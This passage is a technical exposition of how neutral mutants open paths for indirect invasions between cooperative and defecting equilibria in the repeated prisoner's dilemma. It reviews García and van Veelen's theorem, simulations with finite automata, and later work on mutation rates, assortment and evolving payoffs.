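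TFT does better than STFT against both strategies, so it replaces STFT completely and brings the population straight to a cooperative equilibrium. Cooperate-Tit-for-Tat does not replace STFT completely, because it never punishes a defection in round one. STFT earns 3.25 against Cooperate-Tit-for-Tat, which earns only 3 against itself, and the population settles at five sixths Cooperate-Tit-for-Tat and one sixth STFT, where everyone earns 2.875. This mixture is not a Nash equilibrium, since a strategy that defects once, cooperates twice and then copies would earn 3.03 against it. García and van Veelen expect that an indirect invasion will usually set off a short series of further invasions that ends at a new equilibrium.

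Once Cooperate-Tit-for-Tat invades, selection favours STFT, the neutral mutant that made the invasion possible, over ALLD, because STFT earns 3.25 against the invader and ALLD earns only 2.31. In the move from cooperation to defection, the invading defectors instead favoured TFT over the neutral mutant, ALLC. Once STFT's share passes 7/27, an invasion that starts successfully leads all the way to cooperation, whereas defectors that enter a TFT population at the corresponding threshold of 5/9 soon die out. García and van Veelen concluded in 2018 that no equilibrium is fundamentally more stable than any other. That is right if stability means passing these tests, but equilibria that all fail them can still differ greatly in how long they last.

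### Why the same thing works for every equilibrium

García and van Veelen's theorem covers all equilibria, including ones much more complex than TFT and ALLD. The reason is easiest to follow when all residents play the same pure strategy A. Two residents face the same situation in every round, so they always make the same move, either both cooperating or both defecting.

Suppose that A cooperates with itself in at least one round. If A is an equilibrium, the threat of punishment must deter players from defecting in that round, but while everyone plays A, nobody has to punish. A mutant that plays like A but never punishes is therefore neutral. The simplest such mutant plays the sequence of moves that two A players would make, whatever its opponent does. Volij used a similar copy in his defence of ALLD. Once this mutant is common, ALLD earns T instead of R in every round where the mutant cooperates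 and loses nothing in the others. This path towards less cooperation exists at every δ.

Now suppose A defects against itself in some round t. Nobody in an A population cooperates in round t, so a mutant can respond to such cooperation in any way and remain neutral. Suppose the mutant responds by cooperating for the rest of the game. An invader can then follow A's pattern until round t and cooperate there as a signal. If the other player also cooperates in round t, the invader keeps cooperating until that player defects. If the other player defects in round t, the invader defects for the rest of the game.

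Against the neutral mutant, the signal earns S in round t and T in every later round. Two residents earn P in round t and at most R per round afterwards. The invader therefore does better if

(1 − δ)S + δT > (1 − δ)P + δR

which with the running payoffs means δ above 1/2. The invader also does well as it spreads. From round t on, two invaders earn 3 with each other, while at δ = 0.75 the neutral mutant earns only 1 against an invader. So the invaders replace the neutral mutants, and from round t onwards the new population cooperates in every round.

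The invader in this construction profits by exploiting the neutral mutant, and becomes cooperative only towards its own kind. It has to exploit the mutant when the residents already cooperate almost fully. Tat for Tit players, for example, defect once and then always cooperate. A mutant that cooperates in round one lowers its payoff, and mutual cooperation afterwards cannot make up the loss, because the residents enjoy that too. The neutral mutant therefore has to offer more than R. When the residents always defect, mutual cooperation is already an improvement, so STFT's offer of it is enough.

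Evolution can lead away from the alternating strategy ALT towards either less or more cooperation. Two ALT players earn 2.14 each. If a neutral mutant that alternates unconditionally becomes common, ALLD can invade because it earns 2.71 against that mutant. If the common mutant is one that rewards cooperation in round two, the signalling invader earns 3 against it. The table shows how large a share the neutral mutant must reach before a rare invader has an advantage at δ = 0.75.

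| Resident | Neutral mutant | Invader | Share the neutral mutant needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | ALLC | ALLD | 56% |
| ALT | Alternates whatever the other player does | ALLD | 41% |
| ALT | Cooperates for good if the other player cooperates in round two | Signals in round two | 49% |
| ALLD | STFT | Cooperate-Tit-for-Tat | 26% |

Van Veelen and Garcia (2010) concluded in *In and Out of Equilibrium*, the earlier version of their study, that such paths generally exist towards more cooperation as well as towards less. Cooperation can only fall in a fully cooperative population and only rise in a fully defecting one. The theorem alone does not determine where between these extremes a population will spend its time. Van Veelen and Garcia argued that the nature of indirect invasions should keep populations somewhat reciprocal and reasonably cooperative on average, but this depends on how often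 each path is open, not just on whether it exists.

### Which games and strategies the theorem covers

The result requires a high enough continuation probability δ. For pure strategies in the running example, equilibria with any cooperation always have a path to less cooperation. An equilibrium without cooperation has a path to more if δ is above (P − S)/(T − S), which is 1/4 here. Below that threshold, a player can never recover the payoff lost by cooperating. When δ lies between 0 and 1/4, ALLD is RAII even though it is not an ESS. Van Veelen and García map the same boundary for a game in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, and there the threshold is 1/3.

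In the running example, when δ is between 1/4 and 1/3, populations can leave full defection through an indirect invasion. But no equilibrium with any cooperation exists at these values, so further invasions must eventually take them back to defection.

García and van Veelen's theorem extends to other repeated games in which individual and collective interests conflict. The stag hunt, which lacks this conflict, shows why the condition is needed. Suppose that two hunters earn 4 each if both hunt stag, that a hunter who goes after hare always earns 3, and that one who hunts stag alone earns 0. In the repeated version, a population that hunts stag in every round has endless neutral mutants, which differ only in how they would react if somebody hunted hare, so its strategy is not an ESS. But nobody can earn more than 4 in a round. Even if these mutants spread, an invader can at best match the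 residents, and only by hunting stag in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, T is greater than R, so even in a fully cooperative population a player can earn more in a round by defecting.

The theorem also holds if players can leave their partners. Graser and colleagues prove that every pure Nash equilibrium is still open to indirect invasion, and they discuss the extension to finite mixtures. Losing the capacity to punish can now mean failing to leave a defector. They also find a new path out of full defection. A mutant that defects once and then leaves is neutral among defectors, since it defects against one partner after another and earns P each time. Once it is common, another strategy can enter that defects in round one, stays, and cooperates from round two on if its partner has stayed as well. Constant defectors who stay would exploit this strategy in round two, but among partners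 who always leave, it reaches round two only with its own kind, and they cooperate. The path works at any δ above zero, so the option to leave makes full defection less stable in short relationships.

Neutral mutants can also lead a population away from a finite mixture of strategies, because mixtures too have unused instructions that can drift, as Farrell and Ware showed. A population of 70 per cent TFT and 30 per cent ALLC is such a mixture. It is an equilibrium in which defectors earn only 2.43, but selection does not keep its shares fixed. García and van Veelen note that when pairs form at random, a finite mixture is equivalent to a single strategy that randomises after a finite number of histories. The theorem does not extend to every strategy that randomises after infinitely many histories.

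Computer simulations cannot represent every strategy, because some are not computable. García and van Veelen showed that finite automata come arbitrarily close to any deterministic strategy. The automaton can copy the strategy's instructions for the first t rounds and defect afterwards. The later rounds have a total weight of δ^t, so against any opponent that makes the same moves up to that point, the payoffs differ by at most (T − S)δ^t. With the running payoffs and t = 20, this is about 0.013. The automaton may need around a million states, one for each sequence of moves the opponent could have made, which is too many for most simulations. Using automata does not in itself exclude part of the strategy space, but limiting the number of states would.

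### The objection that a path may be too rare to matter

Evolution may not find a path even when a proof shows that it exists. The neutral mutant must arise and drift to a large share, and the right invader must then appear before drift undoes the change. Because the space of strategies is infinite, both events could be very unlikely. Van Veelen and Garcia themselves acknowledged in 2010 that the paths could be rare compared with the size of the space.

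The objection is weak for TFT. Written as an automaton, TFT has two states, each with one move and two transitions. Four of the six possible changes to a single move or transition are neutral. Two of them turn TFT into ALLC, and the other two produce GRIM and a strategy that retaliates for exactly one round, both of which still deter ALLD. So half of the neutral changes leave the population open to ALLD, which is the most obvious invader and a very simple strategy. ALLD is harder to leave, because STFT needs both a new cooperative state and a transition that leads to it. But these changes can accumulate one at a time, because none of them affects behaviour until an opponent cooperates.

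When mutations are rare, neutral mutants take over about as often in large populations as in small ones, although each takeover takes longer in a large population. If a neutral mutation occurs with probability u per birth, a population of N produces about Nu neutral mutants per generation, and each has a 1/N chance of taking over, so takeovers happen at a rate of about u per generation. But the chance that a disadvantageous mutant takes over falls exponentially with N, so populations large enough for selection to be reliable should leave their equilibria mainly through neutral mutants.

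The objection is stronger when mutants are only approximately neutral. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) describes such stepping-stone invasions as always possible unless players make mistakes with positive probability. Complexity costs also break the payoff ties between residents and mutants, although drift can still outweigh very small payoff differences in a small population.

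The kinds of mutants that arise also matter. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* describes simulations in which mutation favours strategies that respond to at least some outcomes with certainty. According to the study, mutation both helps evolution find cooperative equilibria and makes them more robust against neutral invasions. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that every mutant is possible but assigns no probabilities. However, it suggests that a population could keep cooperating for a long time if mutants that stop punishing rarely appear.

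Testing whether these paths matter in practice therefore requires simulations with an open-ended set of strategies. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012) reports perpetual oscillations between cooperation and defection in such a set, and attributes them to indirect invasions. Oscillations alone would not confirm this explanation, because a finite population can also leave an equilibrium when an inferior mutant spreads by chance. A test has to identify each equilibrium the population reaches, follow it until the population leaves, and check whether a neutral mutant had spread before the successful invader gained its advantage. Repeating this at different population sizes would help separate the two explanations, since the spread of inferior mutants should become much rarer as the population grows, while the spread of neutral mutants should not. If large populations stayed at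 one equilibrium for far longer than neutral mutants need to replace the residents, the paths would hardly matter in practice.

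## Simulations that test whether populations move this way

Simulations can measure how often populations leave equilibria through neutral mutants, but only if the runs are long enough for such mutants to replace the residents. In a population of N that is fully replaced each generation, a neutral mutant that takes over by drift needs about 2N generations on average, plus the wait for it to arise. Several early simulations ended before then or soon after, so they could show cooperation evolving but were unlikely to show it collapsing.

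### Early simulations

*The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1987) began this line of research. Its players chose each move according to what had happened in the last three rounds. A round has four possible outcomes, so a strategy needed 4³ = 64 instructions, plus six more for what the player assumed about the three rounds before the game began. That allows 2⁷⁰ strategies, or about 10²¹. Each population had 20 players, and each game lasted 151 rounds. Offspring combined the instructions of two parents, and an instruction mutated in about half of the offspring.

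In Axelrod's main experiment, players evolved against eight fixed programs. An entry's scores against these eight predicted almost perfectly how well it had done in his second tournament. Most of the 40 runs produced strategies much like TFT. In eleven runs, the typical player did substantially better than TFT by opening with a defection, finding out whether the opponent could be exploited, and moving to mutual cooperation if not. But the eight opponents never evolved, so the experiment could not test whether a strategy survives once everyone uses it.

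In ten further runs, the players met each other instead. They started with random strategies, and cooperation declined at first because few opponents responded to it. After ten or twenty generations, reciprocators began to spread and cooperation recovered. García and van Veelen cite this study as an early example of cycles, with runs of 50 to 150 generations, but Axelrod himself describes runs of 50 generations, with one decline and one recovery. The decline came before reciprocity was established, so it does not show a cooperative equilibrium collapsing. With 20 players, a neutral mutant needs about 40 generations to take over, so the runs ended around when such a collapse became possible.

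Axelrod noticed that some instructions were rarely used and could become universal just because the players who carried them also had useful ones. Different runs ended with different versions of these instructions. He took this as evidence that some results of evolution are arbitrary, but did not discuss whether such changes could make a population easier to invade.

In 1993, David Fogel represented strategies as automata with up to eight states, which can respond to events more than three rounds in the past. García and van Veelen report that he used 100 players and ran most simulations for 200 generations, and a few for up to 1,000. Cooperation emerged among defectors, through strategies as reciprocal as TFT, but the runs were too short to show whether it would last, because a single neutral takeover in a population of 100 takes about 200 generations. Van Veelen and García make a similar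 objection to Ho's 1996 simulations, which lasted only 100 generations and seem to contain too few transitions to support strong conclusions.

Kristian Lindgren saw cooperation collapse and recover in simulations published in 1991, some of which ran for 90,000 generations. W. Brian Arthur, in *Simple Dynamics with Rich Implications*, explains that Lindgren's players occasionally made mistakes and that mutation could lengthen their memory, up to a length of five according to García and van Veelen. These cycles are only indirect evidence for the theorem. Mistakes give many otherwise neutral mutants a slight advantage or disadvantage, so a collapse in a noisy population may have a different cause. Noise can also favour strategies that last. In one of the noisy models in *Evolutionary Dynamics in Game-Theoretic Models*, a population of finite automata evolved a very robust strategy that corrects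 errors.

### A model with automata of any size

García and van Veelen used simulations to observe how populations leave equilibria. The simulations start with a population of N players who all use ALLD, written as an automaton with one state. In each generation, the program pairs the players at random, and each pair plays a game of random length. The program then draws N offspring one by one, choosing each parent with a probability proportional to its payoff. Each offspring has a small probability of mutating.

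A mutation adds a state to an automaton, deletes a state, changes the move that the player makes in a state, or changes which state follows a given move by the opponent. A series of these mutations can turn any automaton into any other, so every finite automaton can eventually appear. The number of states has no upper limit, but very large automata may rarely appear in practice, because García and van Veelen set the rates of adding and deleting states so that automata would stop growing at some point. Otherwise, automata tend to accumulate states that barely affect their behaviour, which slows the computation.

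Two automata with different states can represent the same strategy. For example, an automaton with five states that defects in all of them is still ALLD. The program therefore reduces each automaton to its smallest equivalent form before comparing it with others. This ensures that a neutral mutant in the results would respond differently to some opponent than the resident strategy would.

Drift in this model comes partly from the random length of the games. Partners who happen to play many rounds earn more in total, whatever their strategies. If everyone cooperates and δ = 0.75, this luck raises the variance in the number of offspring by three quarters. Neutral mutants then drift about as fast as they would with games of equal length in a population a little over half the size.

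### Deciding when a population has left an equilibrium

New mutants keep appearing and most soon die out, so a population is seldom uniform. García and van Veelen rank the strategies from most to least common and count how many are needed to cover 90 per cent of the players. If one strategy is enough, they treat the population as playing only that strategy. If it takes two or three, they record those in order of frequency. Populations that need more than three are rare and go into a separate category. For example, a population with 65 per cent A, 30 per cent B and 5 per cent C counts as a mixture of A and B, with A the more common.

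Each run then becomes a sequence of these categories. If ALLC drifts into a TFT population and replaces it before ALLD enters, the sequence is:

1. TFT
2. TFT and ALLC
3. ALLC and TFT
4. ALLC
5. ALLC and ALLD

At each step, the program uses the payoffs to classify the entering strategy as an equal, better or worse performer. An exit from an equilibrium counts as an indirect invasion if one or more neutral mutants enter, followed by a better performer. If a worse performer enters instead, the exit counts as a different kind, whether or not neutral mutants came first.

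Neutral mutants can be equilibria too. A population might drift from TFT to GRIM and then to ALLC before ALLD enters. García and van Veelen count this whole chain as one indirect invasion, rather than as one starting from TFT and another from GRIM, because long periods of drift would otherwise inflate the count.

### Finding the best reply to an automaton

The program also has to determine whether a strategy is a Nash equilibrium. It cannot compare the strategy with infinitely many alternatives, but it does not need to, because the best move against an automaton depends only on the automaton's current state. Let W(i) be the highest total payoff an opponent can expect from now on when the automaton is in state i. Then

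W(i) = the larger, over the moves a = C and a = D, of π(a, i) + δW(j)

where π(a, i) is what the opponent earns in this round by making move a, and j is the state that follows. The equation is circular, since each value depends on the others. García and van Veelen solve it by repetition, a method known as value iteration. They start with values that are too low, put them into the right-hand side to get better ones, and repeat until the values settle. This works because δ is below 1, so each repetition shrinks the remaining error by at least that factor.

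An opponent who cooperates sends TFT to its cooperating state, and an opponent who defects sends it to its defecting state. With the running payoffs and δ = 0.75, the equations are

W(C) = the larger of 3 + 0.75W(C) and 4 + 0.75W(D)

W(D) = the larger of 0 + 0.75W(C) and 1 + 0.75W(D)

In both lines, the first option is to cooperate and the second is to defect. The table shows what happens if both values start at zero.

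| Repetition | W(C) | W(D) | Best move in both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Defect |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | Cooperate |
| 3 | 7.5 | 4.5 | Cooperate |
| 4 | 8.625 | 5.625 | Cooperate |
| Limit | 12 | 9 | Cooperate |

The first repetition counts only one round, so defection looks better. With two rounds, the opponent gains more from TFT's cooperation in the next round than from defecting now. The values then approach 12 and 9. Multiplying 12 by 1 − δ gives an average of 3 per round. TFT earns the same against itself, so it is a Nash equilibrium.

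ALLC fails the same test. It has only one state, so it keeps cooperating after a defection, and the value of that state is W = 4 + 0.75W = 16. Always defecting against ALLC therefore earns an average of 4 per round, while ALLC earns only 3 against itself.

The repetitions approach the exact values without reaching them, so a computer might find a small difference between 3 and its estimate and wrongly reject TFT. García and van Veelen therefore use the repetitions only to find the best reply. They then use the same procedure to calculate what this reply earns against the automaton and what the automaton earns against itself, so that any rounding errors are the same.

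The best reply to TFT is to cooperate in both states, as ALLC does. So the algorithm that confirms TFT as an equilibrium also finds ALLC, the neutral mutant whose spread can let ALLD invade.

### What the simulations found

García and van Veelen simulated the model with the running payoffs, δ = 0.75 and a mutation probability of 10⁻⁴ per player per generation. In populations of 512 and 1,024, the average payoff repeatedly rose and fell as the players moved between defection and cooperation. The changes were smoother in the larger population, where random differences average out more.

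Large populations spent nearly all their time at Nash equilibria, as the theory predicts. The prediction fit small populations less well because chance often outweighs small payoff differences in them. Even for large populations, the measured time at equilibrium is a lower bound, because the algorithm can only test pure strategies and some mixtures may also have been equilibria.

Van Veelen and Garcia concluded in 2010 that a reasonable mutation process can find the paths for indirect invasions. In later simulations, indirect invasions made up more than 80 per cent of the transitions out of equilibria for populations above 500, and all of them for populations of 1,000.

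The increase with population size also supports the theory. If only one player is replaced at a time, a TFT mutant in a population of 100 defectors has about a 0.4 per cent chance of taking over without help from STFT, compared with 1 per cent for a neutral mutant. Among 512 defectors, TFT's chance falls to about two in ten million, while a neutral mutant's falls only to about two in a thousand. García and van Veelen's model replaces everyone at once, so the exact numbers would differ, but direct takeovers against selection should become negligible over the same range of sizes.

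The percentages do not measure how often populations leave an equilibrium. With a mutation probability of 10⁻⁴, a new mutant appears about once every 20 generations in a population of 512. Even if every mutant were neutral, one would take over only about once every 10,000 generations. A population can therefore stay at an equilibrium for a very long time, even if indirect invasions account for every exit.

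### What the classification could hide

The 90 per cent threshold is a compromise. If it were above 99.8 per cent, a single mutant among 512 players would count as a departure, and the results would include many disadvantageous mutants that die out a generation later. If it were 50 per cent, nearly all mixtures of two strategies would count as pure. At 90 per cent, the method still misses mixtures in which one strategy makes up less than a tenth of the population.

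The 10 per cent threshold also determines which neutral mutants the method can detect. In the examples of indirect invasion from TFT, ALT and ALLD at δ = 0.75, the neutral mutant has to reach between 26 and 56 per cent of the population before the invader gains an advantage. These shares are all well above the threshold, so the method should detect such invasions. But at δ = 0.99, where games last longer, STFT has to reach only about 1 per cent of a population of defectors before a rare TFT mutant gains an advantage. The population would still count as pure ALLD, so the results could miss STFT's role. The figures for δ = 0.75 may therefore not apply to much longer games.

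Some of the exits that García and van Veelen count may also be only temporary. They count an indirect invasion when an invader enters with an advantage, even if some of the original residents remain. For example, if ALLC has drifted to 75 per cent of a TFT population, a few ALLD players can grow to about 38 per cent before TFT drives them out. This would seem to count as an indirect invasion under the published rule, although the population never settles on defection. García and van Veelen's percentages are therefore better evidence of how invasions begin than of where they end.

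Mixed equilibria could also bias the count. García and van Veelen found that populations typically leave a mixture of two strategies when one takes over by chance, even though selection favours keeping both. This does not require a neutral mutant. If the count omits many of these exits because the algorithm cannot confirm that a mixture is an equilibrium, it overstates the share of indirect invasions. Mixtures last longer in larger populations, which should reduce this problem, but those populations also spend more time in states that the method cannot classify as equilibria.

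### Why much larger populations might behave differently

The largest population in these results had 1,024 players, and the trend towards 100 per cent may not continue indefinitely. Neutral takeovers take longer in larger populations. With 100,000 players, one would take around 200,000 generations if games had a fixed length, and somewhat more than half that if their length were random.

ALLD gains an advantage once ALLC makes up 5/9 of a TFT population, and can take over by selection alone once ALLC reaches 5/6. Among 1,024 players, ALLC takes a few hundred generations to drift from the first threshold to the second, and a few dozen mutants of all kinds appear in that time. If none of them is ALLD, ALLC can pass both thresholds. Among 100,000 players, hundreds of thousands of mutants would appear during the same change. Some would almost certainly be ALLD, and their failed invasions would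 push ALLC back before it reached 5/6.

So ALLC and ALLD might hardly ever displace TFT in a very large population, even though they can. TFT still isn't safe, because more mutant strategies also arise in a larger population, and some of them may exploit ALLC without doing as badly against TFT as ALLD does. The existing results do not show which effect is stronger.

The method of classifying populations would also need to change. If every mutant were new and neutral, two players drawn at random from a population of 1,024 would have the same strategy about 83 per cent of the time. With 100,000 players and the same mutation probability, the figure would be about 5 per cent. Three strategies would then rarely cover 90 per cent of the population, so nearly every state would fall into the category for populations that need more than three strategies to reach that share. It might be better to group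 strategies that behave identically when they play each other, and track how many players in each group would still punish a defector.

### Later work

The measurements come from one research team and one way of mutating automata. García and van Veelen also wrote *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* with two others, so the oscillations it reports are not an independent replication. García and van Veelen expect similar results if players reproduce one at a time, or if strategies can do things that finite automata cannot, such as count without limit. For these more capable strategies, the theorem supports the existence of paths, but how often populations take them would have to be measured again.

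Two more recent studies select strategies differently. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) compares the effects of memory length, remembering one's own moves, and randomising. It also considers populations in which players do not meet at random. But its strategies have limited memory, so it does not test what happens when mutation can produce any strategy.

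*Complete Spaces* (2026) examines when such limits are harmless. It calls a set of strategies complete if conclusions about that set provably still hold when players can use more complex strategies. Researchers could then identify equilibria much more easily, because they would not have to check every possible deviation. It is harder to infer from a restricted set how often indirect invasions occur, because a smaller set can contain the same equilibria but give populations fewer ways to leave them. The frequency of these invasions also depends on how many neutral mutants arise and how many of them no longer punish defection.

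## What decides how much cooperation evolves

A population that keeps moving between cooperation and defection may cooperate nearly all the time or hardly ever. Hilbe and colleagues point out that how much it cooperates depends on how long the cooperative periods last compared with the defecting ones.

### A calculation with two states

Let λ_C be the chance per generation that a cooperating population turns to defection, and λ_D the chance that a defecting population turns to cooperation. Cooperation then lasts 1/λ_C generations on average and defection 1/λ_D, so the share of time spent cooperating is

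λ_D/(λ_C + λ_D)

Doubling both chances leaves this share unchanged. The level of cooperation depends on how fast one kind of exit happens relative to the other, so we can infer little about it from the finding that indirect invasions account for most exits in large populations.

Suppose that cooperation and defection each end when a neutral mutant takes over and a mutant that benefits from the change soon invades. Neutral mutants take over at about the rate at which they arise per birth, whatever the population size. If 10 per cent of the mutants in a cooperating population are neutral and no longer punish, and 5 per cent of those in a defecting population are neutral and reward cooperation, then periods of cooperation last half as long on average as periods of defection, so the population cooperates a third of the time. As long as mutations are rare, neither the mutation rate nor the population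 size affects this fraction.

The share of cooperation changes a great deal if the mutants that end either cooperation or defection no longer need drift to spread. In a population of 512, a neutral mutant takes over once in 512 attempts. If selection favoured the mutants that lead out of defection, so that one in ten took over, defection would end about 51 times as fast and the share of cooperation would rise from a third to 96 per cent. The level of cooperation therefore depends on which mutants arise in each state and on whether they spread by drift or selection.

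### Which mutants follow which

Most models let any strategy mutate into any other with equal probability. García and Traulsen dropped this assumption, starting with two strategies that mutate into each other at different rates. The share of time the population spends playing each strategy depends on how often that strategy arises from the other, multiplied by its chance of taking over. A large enough bias in mutation can therefore reverse any advantage in payoff, unless selection is infinitely strong.

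The mutation bias needed to offset selection depends on population size. Suppose that each extra point of payoff raises a player's reproductive success by about a tenth. With the payoffs from the running example and 100 players, a TFT mutant is about 120 times as likely to take over an ALLD population as an ALLD mutant is to take over a TFT population, so ALLD mutants would have to arise about 120 times as often to cancel the advantage. With 1,000 players, the factor exceeds 10²¹. When two strategies are neutral relative to each other, neither has an advantage, so any mutation bias carries over in full to the time the population spends at each. Large populations mostly leave an equilibrium through a neutral first step, so the pattern of mutation should matter most at those steps.

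García and Traulsen then used their set of eight strategies, each written as three binary digits, to compare uniform mutation with a rule under which a mutation changes one digit. Under uniform mutation, TFT was the most common strategy over a wide range of selection strengths, and ALLD overtook it only when selection was very strong. Under the one-digit rule, ALLD overtook TFT under much weaker selection, and populations spent less time cooperating.

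This is partly because TFT and ALLD differ in two digits, so TFT can no longer arise directly among defectors. Among 100 defectors, a TFT mutant takes over about 0.4 times as often as a neutral STFT mutant. Uniform mutation produces both equally often, so together they replace ALLD about 40 per cent more often than STFT would alone. The one-digit rule also prevents TFT from mutating directly into ALLD, but selection already made ALLD very unlikely to take over a TFT population.

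ALLC and ALLD differ in all three digits, but this gives cooperators little protection because every step from ALLC to ALLD is advantageous. ALLC earns 3 against itself, while a mutant that cooperates once and then does the opposite of its opponent's last move earns 3.75 against ALLC. A strategy that cooperates once and then always defects can replace that mutant, and ALLD can replace this strategy in turn. A long series of advantageous steps may take less time than a single neutral step.

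The one-digit rule is only one reasonable choice. When García and Traulsen swapped the labels of two strategies, changing which strategies were neighbours but not the payoffs, the most common strategy under strong selection was one that defects once and then always cooperates. Stewart and Plotkin, in *The evolvability of cooperation under local and non-local mutations*, also found that mutual cooperation evolves less easily when mutations make only small changes, in their case to the probabilities of memory-one strategies. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that adding even a single one-way mutation, such as from TFT to ALLC, to the replicator dynamics of ALLC, ALLD and TFT can set off lasting cycles.

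### More frequent mutation

The two-state calculation assumes that a population settles before the next mutant arrives. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, by Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, examines populations where mutants arrive much faster. Players use reactive strategies in an endless game with benefit b and cost c. When a player revises their strategy, they pick a new one at random with probability u. Otherwise, they compare payoffs with a random member of the population and tend to copy that member's strategy if it earned more.

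With u = 0.01 and populations of 100 or 200, substantial cooperation evolved even when b was less than twice c, the usual threshold when mutations are rare. For 100 players, the best values of u were between 0.01 and 0.03, or between 0.03 and 0.05 with memory-one strategies.

Cooperation is highest at an intermediate mutation rate u. At u = 1 everyone behaves at random, so half of all moves are cooperative. As u falls, cooperation first drops towards zero, then jumps to nearly 100 per cent at around u = 0.1, and declines again as mutations become very rare.

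A smaller model with only ALLD, ALLC and a generous TFT that forgives 10 per cent of defections reproduces this pattern. With 100 players, b = 1 and c = 0.7, about 90 per cent of moves were cooperative when u was between roughly 2.5 and 6 per cent. When u was 0.4 per cent or less, almost all players defected almost all the time.

Frequent mutation changes both exit rates in favour of cooperation. Generous TFT does better than ALLD in this example once it makes up about 26 per cent of the population, and a steady supply of mutants helps it reach that share. Mutation also keeps a few defectors among the cooperators, which makes ALLC slightly worse than generous TFT. If 1 per cent of players always defect, the difference in payoff is only 0.0063, but when players revise their strategies one at a time, this difference cuts an ALLC mutant's chance of taking over from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per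 cent. When Tkadlec and colleagues replaced ALLC with a second copy of ALLD, cooperation stayed high at all sufficiently low mutation rates, which confirms that drift towards ALLC had ended it.

Boyd and Lorberbaum's mixes of mutants could undermine both cooperation and defection, but the mix that mutation produces here mostly undermines defection. This result does not depend on having many cooperative mutants, since the three-strategy model behaved the same way when mutation favoured ALLD.

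The protection that a constant trickle of defectors offers depends on mutation being frequent. The mutation probability in García and van Veelen's simulations, 10⁻⁴, was too low to provide much of it. Experiments suggest that people try new strategies far more often than that, so the higher rates are probably more relevant to learning and imitation than to genes. No single mutation rate is best in all cases. In the spatial simulations of *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, evolution followed a qualitatively different path once the mutation rate passed about 2.5 per cent.

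### Meeting one's own type

In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, Van Veelen, García, David Rand and Martin Nowak studied repetition with and without population structure, which changes who meets whom. With repetition alone, the oscillating populations defected more than they cooperated, but adding a small amount of structure made cooperation common.

The number α describes population structure. With probability α, a player meets someone with the same strategy, regardless of how common that strategy is. With probability 1 − α, the player meets a random member of the population. Players meet their own strategy more often than chance when, for example, relatives live close together or people imitate those they interact with.

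Their map of outcomes has the continuation probability δ on one axis and α on the other. Its most important boundary is easy to calculate for the running payoffs. A rare TFT mutant among defectors earns 3 when it meets its own type and δ when it meets a defector, so it does better than the residents' 1 if

3α + (1 − α)δ > 1, which rearranges to α > (1 − δ)/(3 − δ)

No other mutant can invade at a lower α, because each has to cooperate with a defector at least once before it can recognise its own kind.

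| δ | Expected rounds | α above which selection favours leaving ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% |

Above α = 1/3, selection favors cooperation even without repetition. At the bottom of the map, where α = 0, populations can leave defection only by drift or against selection, and for very low δ they cannot sustain cooperation at all. Between these extremes, more repetition can make up for less assortment, and vice versa. In long games, even an α too low to support cooperation in a single round can make defection unstable.

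Assortment does much less to protect cooperators from drift. At δ = 0.75 and without assortment, a TFT population can tolerate a 56 per cent share of ALLC before defectors gain an advantage. Raising α from zero to one ninth increases that limit to 67 per cent, but ALLC can still drift past it. The main effect of assortment is that selection now carries populations out of defection. In the two-state calculation, that change raised cooperation from a third to 96 per cent.

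Not every kind of structure has this effect. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* compares one population of 200 players with 100 groups of two. In the single population, cooperation rose from almost none to almost complete as its benefit increased. In the groups of two, it stayed near one half largely regardless of the benefit, as long as mutations were rare. Dividing the population therefore increased cooperation when the benefit was low and reduced it when the benefit was high. One likely reason is that in a group of two, lowering a partner's payoff helps a player as much as raising their own, which is also why very small populations favour extortion.

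### When the payoffs evolve too

So far the payoffs have been fixed, but organisms can also evolve to invest more or less in each cooperative act. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, simulated populations of 100 players using memory-one strategies in an endlessly repeated game. Cooperating initially lowered a player's own payoff by c = 1 and raised the other player's by b = 3. At first, only the strategies evolved, and cooperation became common. Then mutations also began to raise or lower b and c together, so that b = 1.25c + 1.75.

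In a cooperating population, a mutant with a higher benefit b and a higher cost c earns more, because b − c rises with c. Selection therefore pushed both upwards, but the ratio b/c fell and cooperation collapsed.

The collapse follows from the number of strategies that can resist invasion. Stewart and Plotkin derived exact conditions for a memory-one strategy to be evolutionarily robust in this game. The last two columns below show the results of applying these conditions to strategies that always cooperate with their own kind and to those that always defect with it.

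| c | b | b − c | b/c | Robust share of cooperative strategies | Robust share of defecting strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 71% | 13% |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 1.6 | 26% | 27% |
| 10 | 14.25 | 4.25 | 1.43 | 18% | 32% |

By the last row, mutual cooperation would yield more than twice the payoff it did at the start, but mutants can displace most of the strategies that sustain cooperation. The population's average payoff may even end up lower than it began.

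The result depends on the assumed trade-off between b and c. Cooperation remained stable when mutations raised b without raising c. When costs rose faster than benefits, populations became more cooperative while the rewards for cooperating shrank. If players could also evolve to recover part of what they lost to defectors, the game eventually stopped being a prisoner's dilemma, and most players took turns cooperating. Stewart and Plotkin give the example of marine bacteria that share molecules for collecting iron. A mutation that improves uptake of these molecules raises both the benefit and the metabolic cost, and defectors are common in such populations.

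### The view that each step must pay

All these models let a population acquire the ability to reciprocate by chance. André (2023), in *Adaptive parsimony as an evolutionary solution to the equilibrium selection problem*, argues that biological evolution rarely works that way. Selection that depends on rare mutants meeting each other is weak, because its strength is proportional to how common the mutants are. In Boyd and Lorberbaum's example with 2 per cent STFT, a longer memory that reduced the payoff by more than 0.011 per round would have cancelled TF2T's gain on TFT. André thinks it matters more which strategies a population can reach through steps that are each advantageous.

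His condition uses a measure of how many mutational changes separate two strategies. Strategy A′ can evolve from A in one step if

V(A′, A) > V(A″, A) for every strategy A″ closer to A than A′ is

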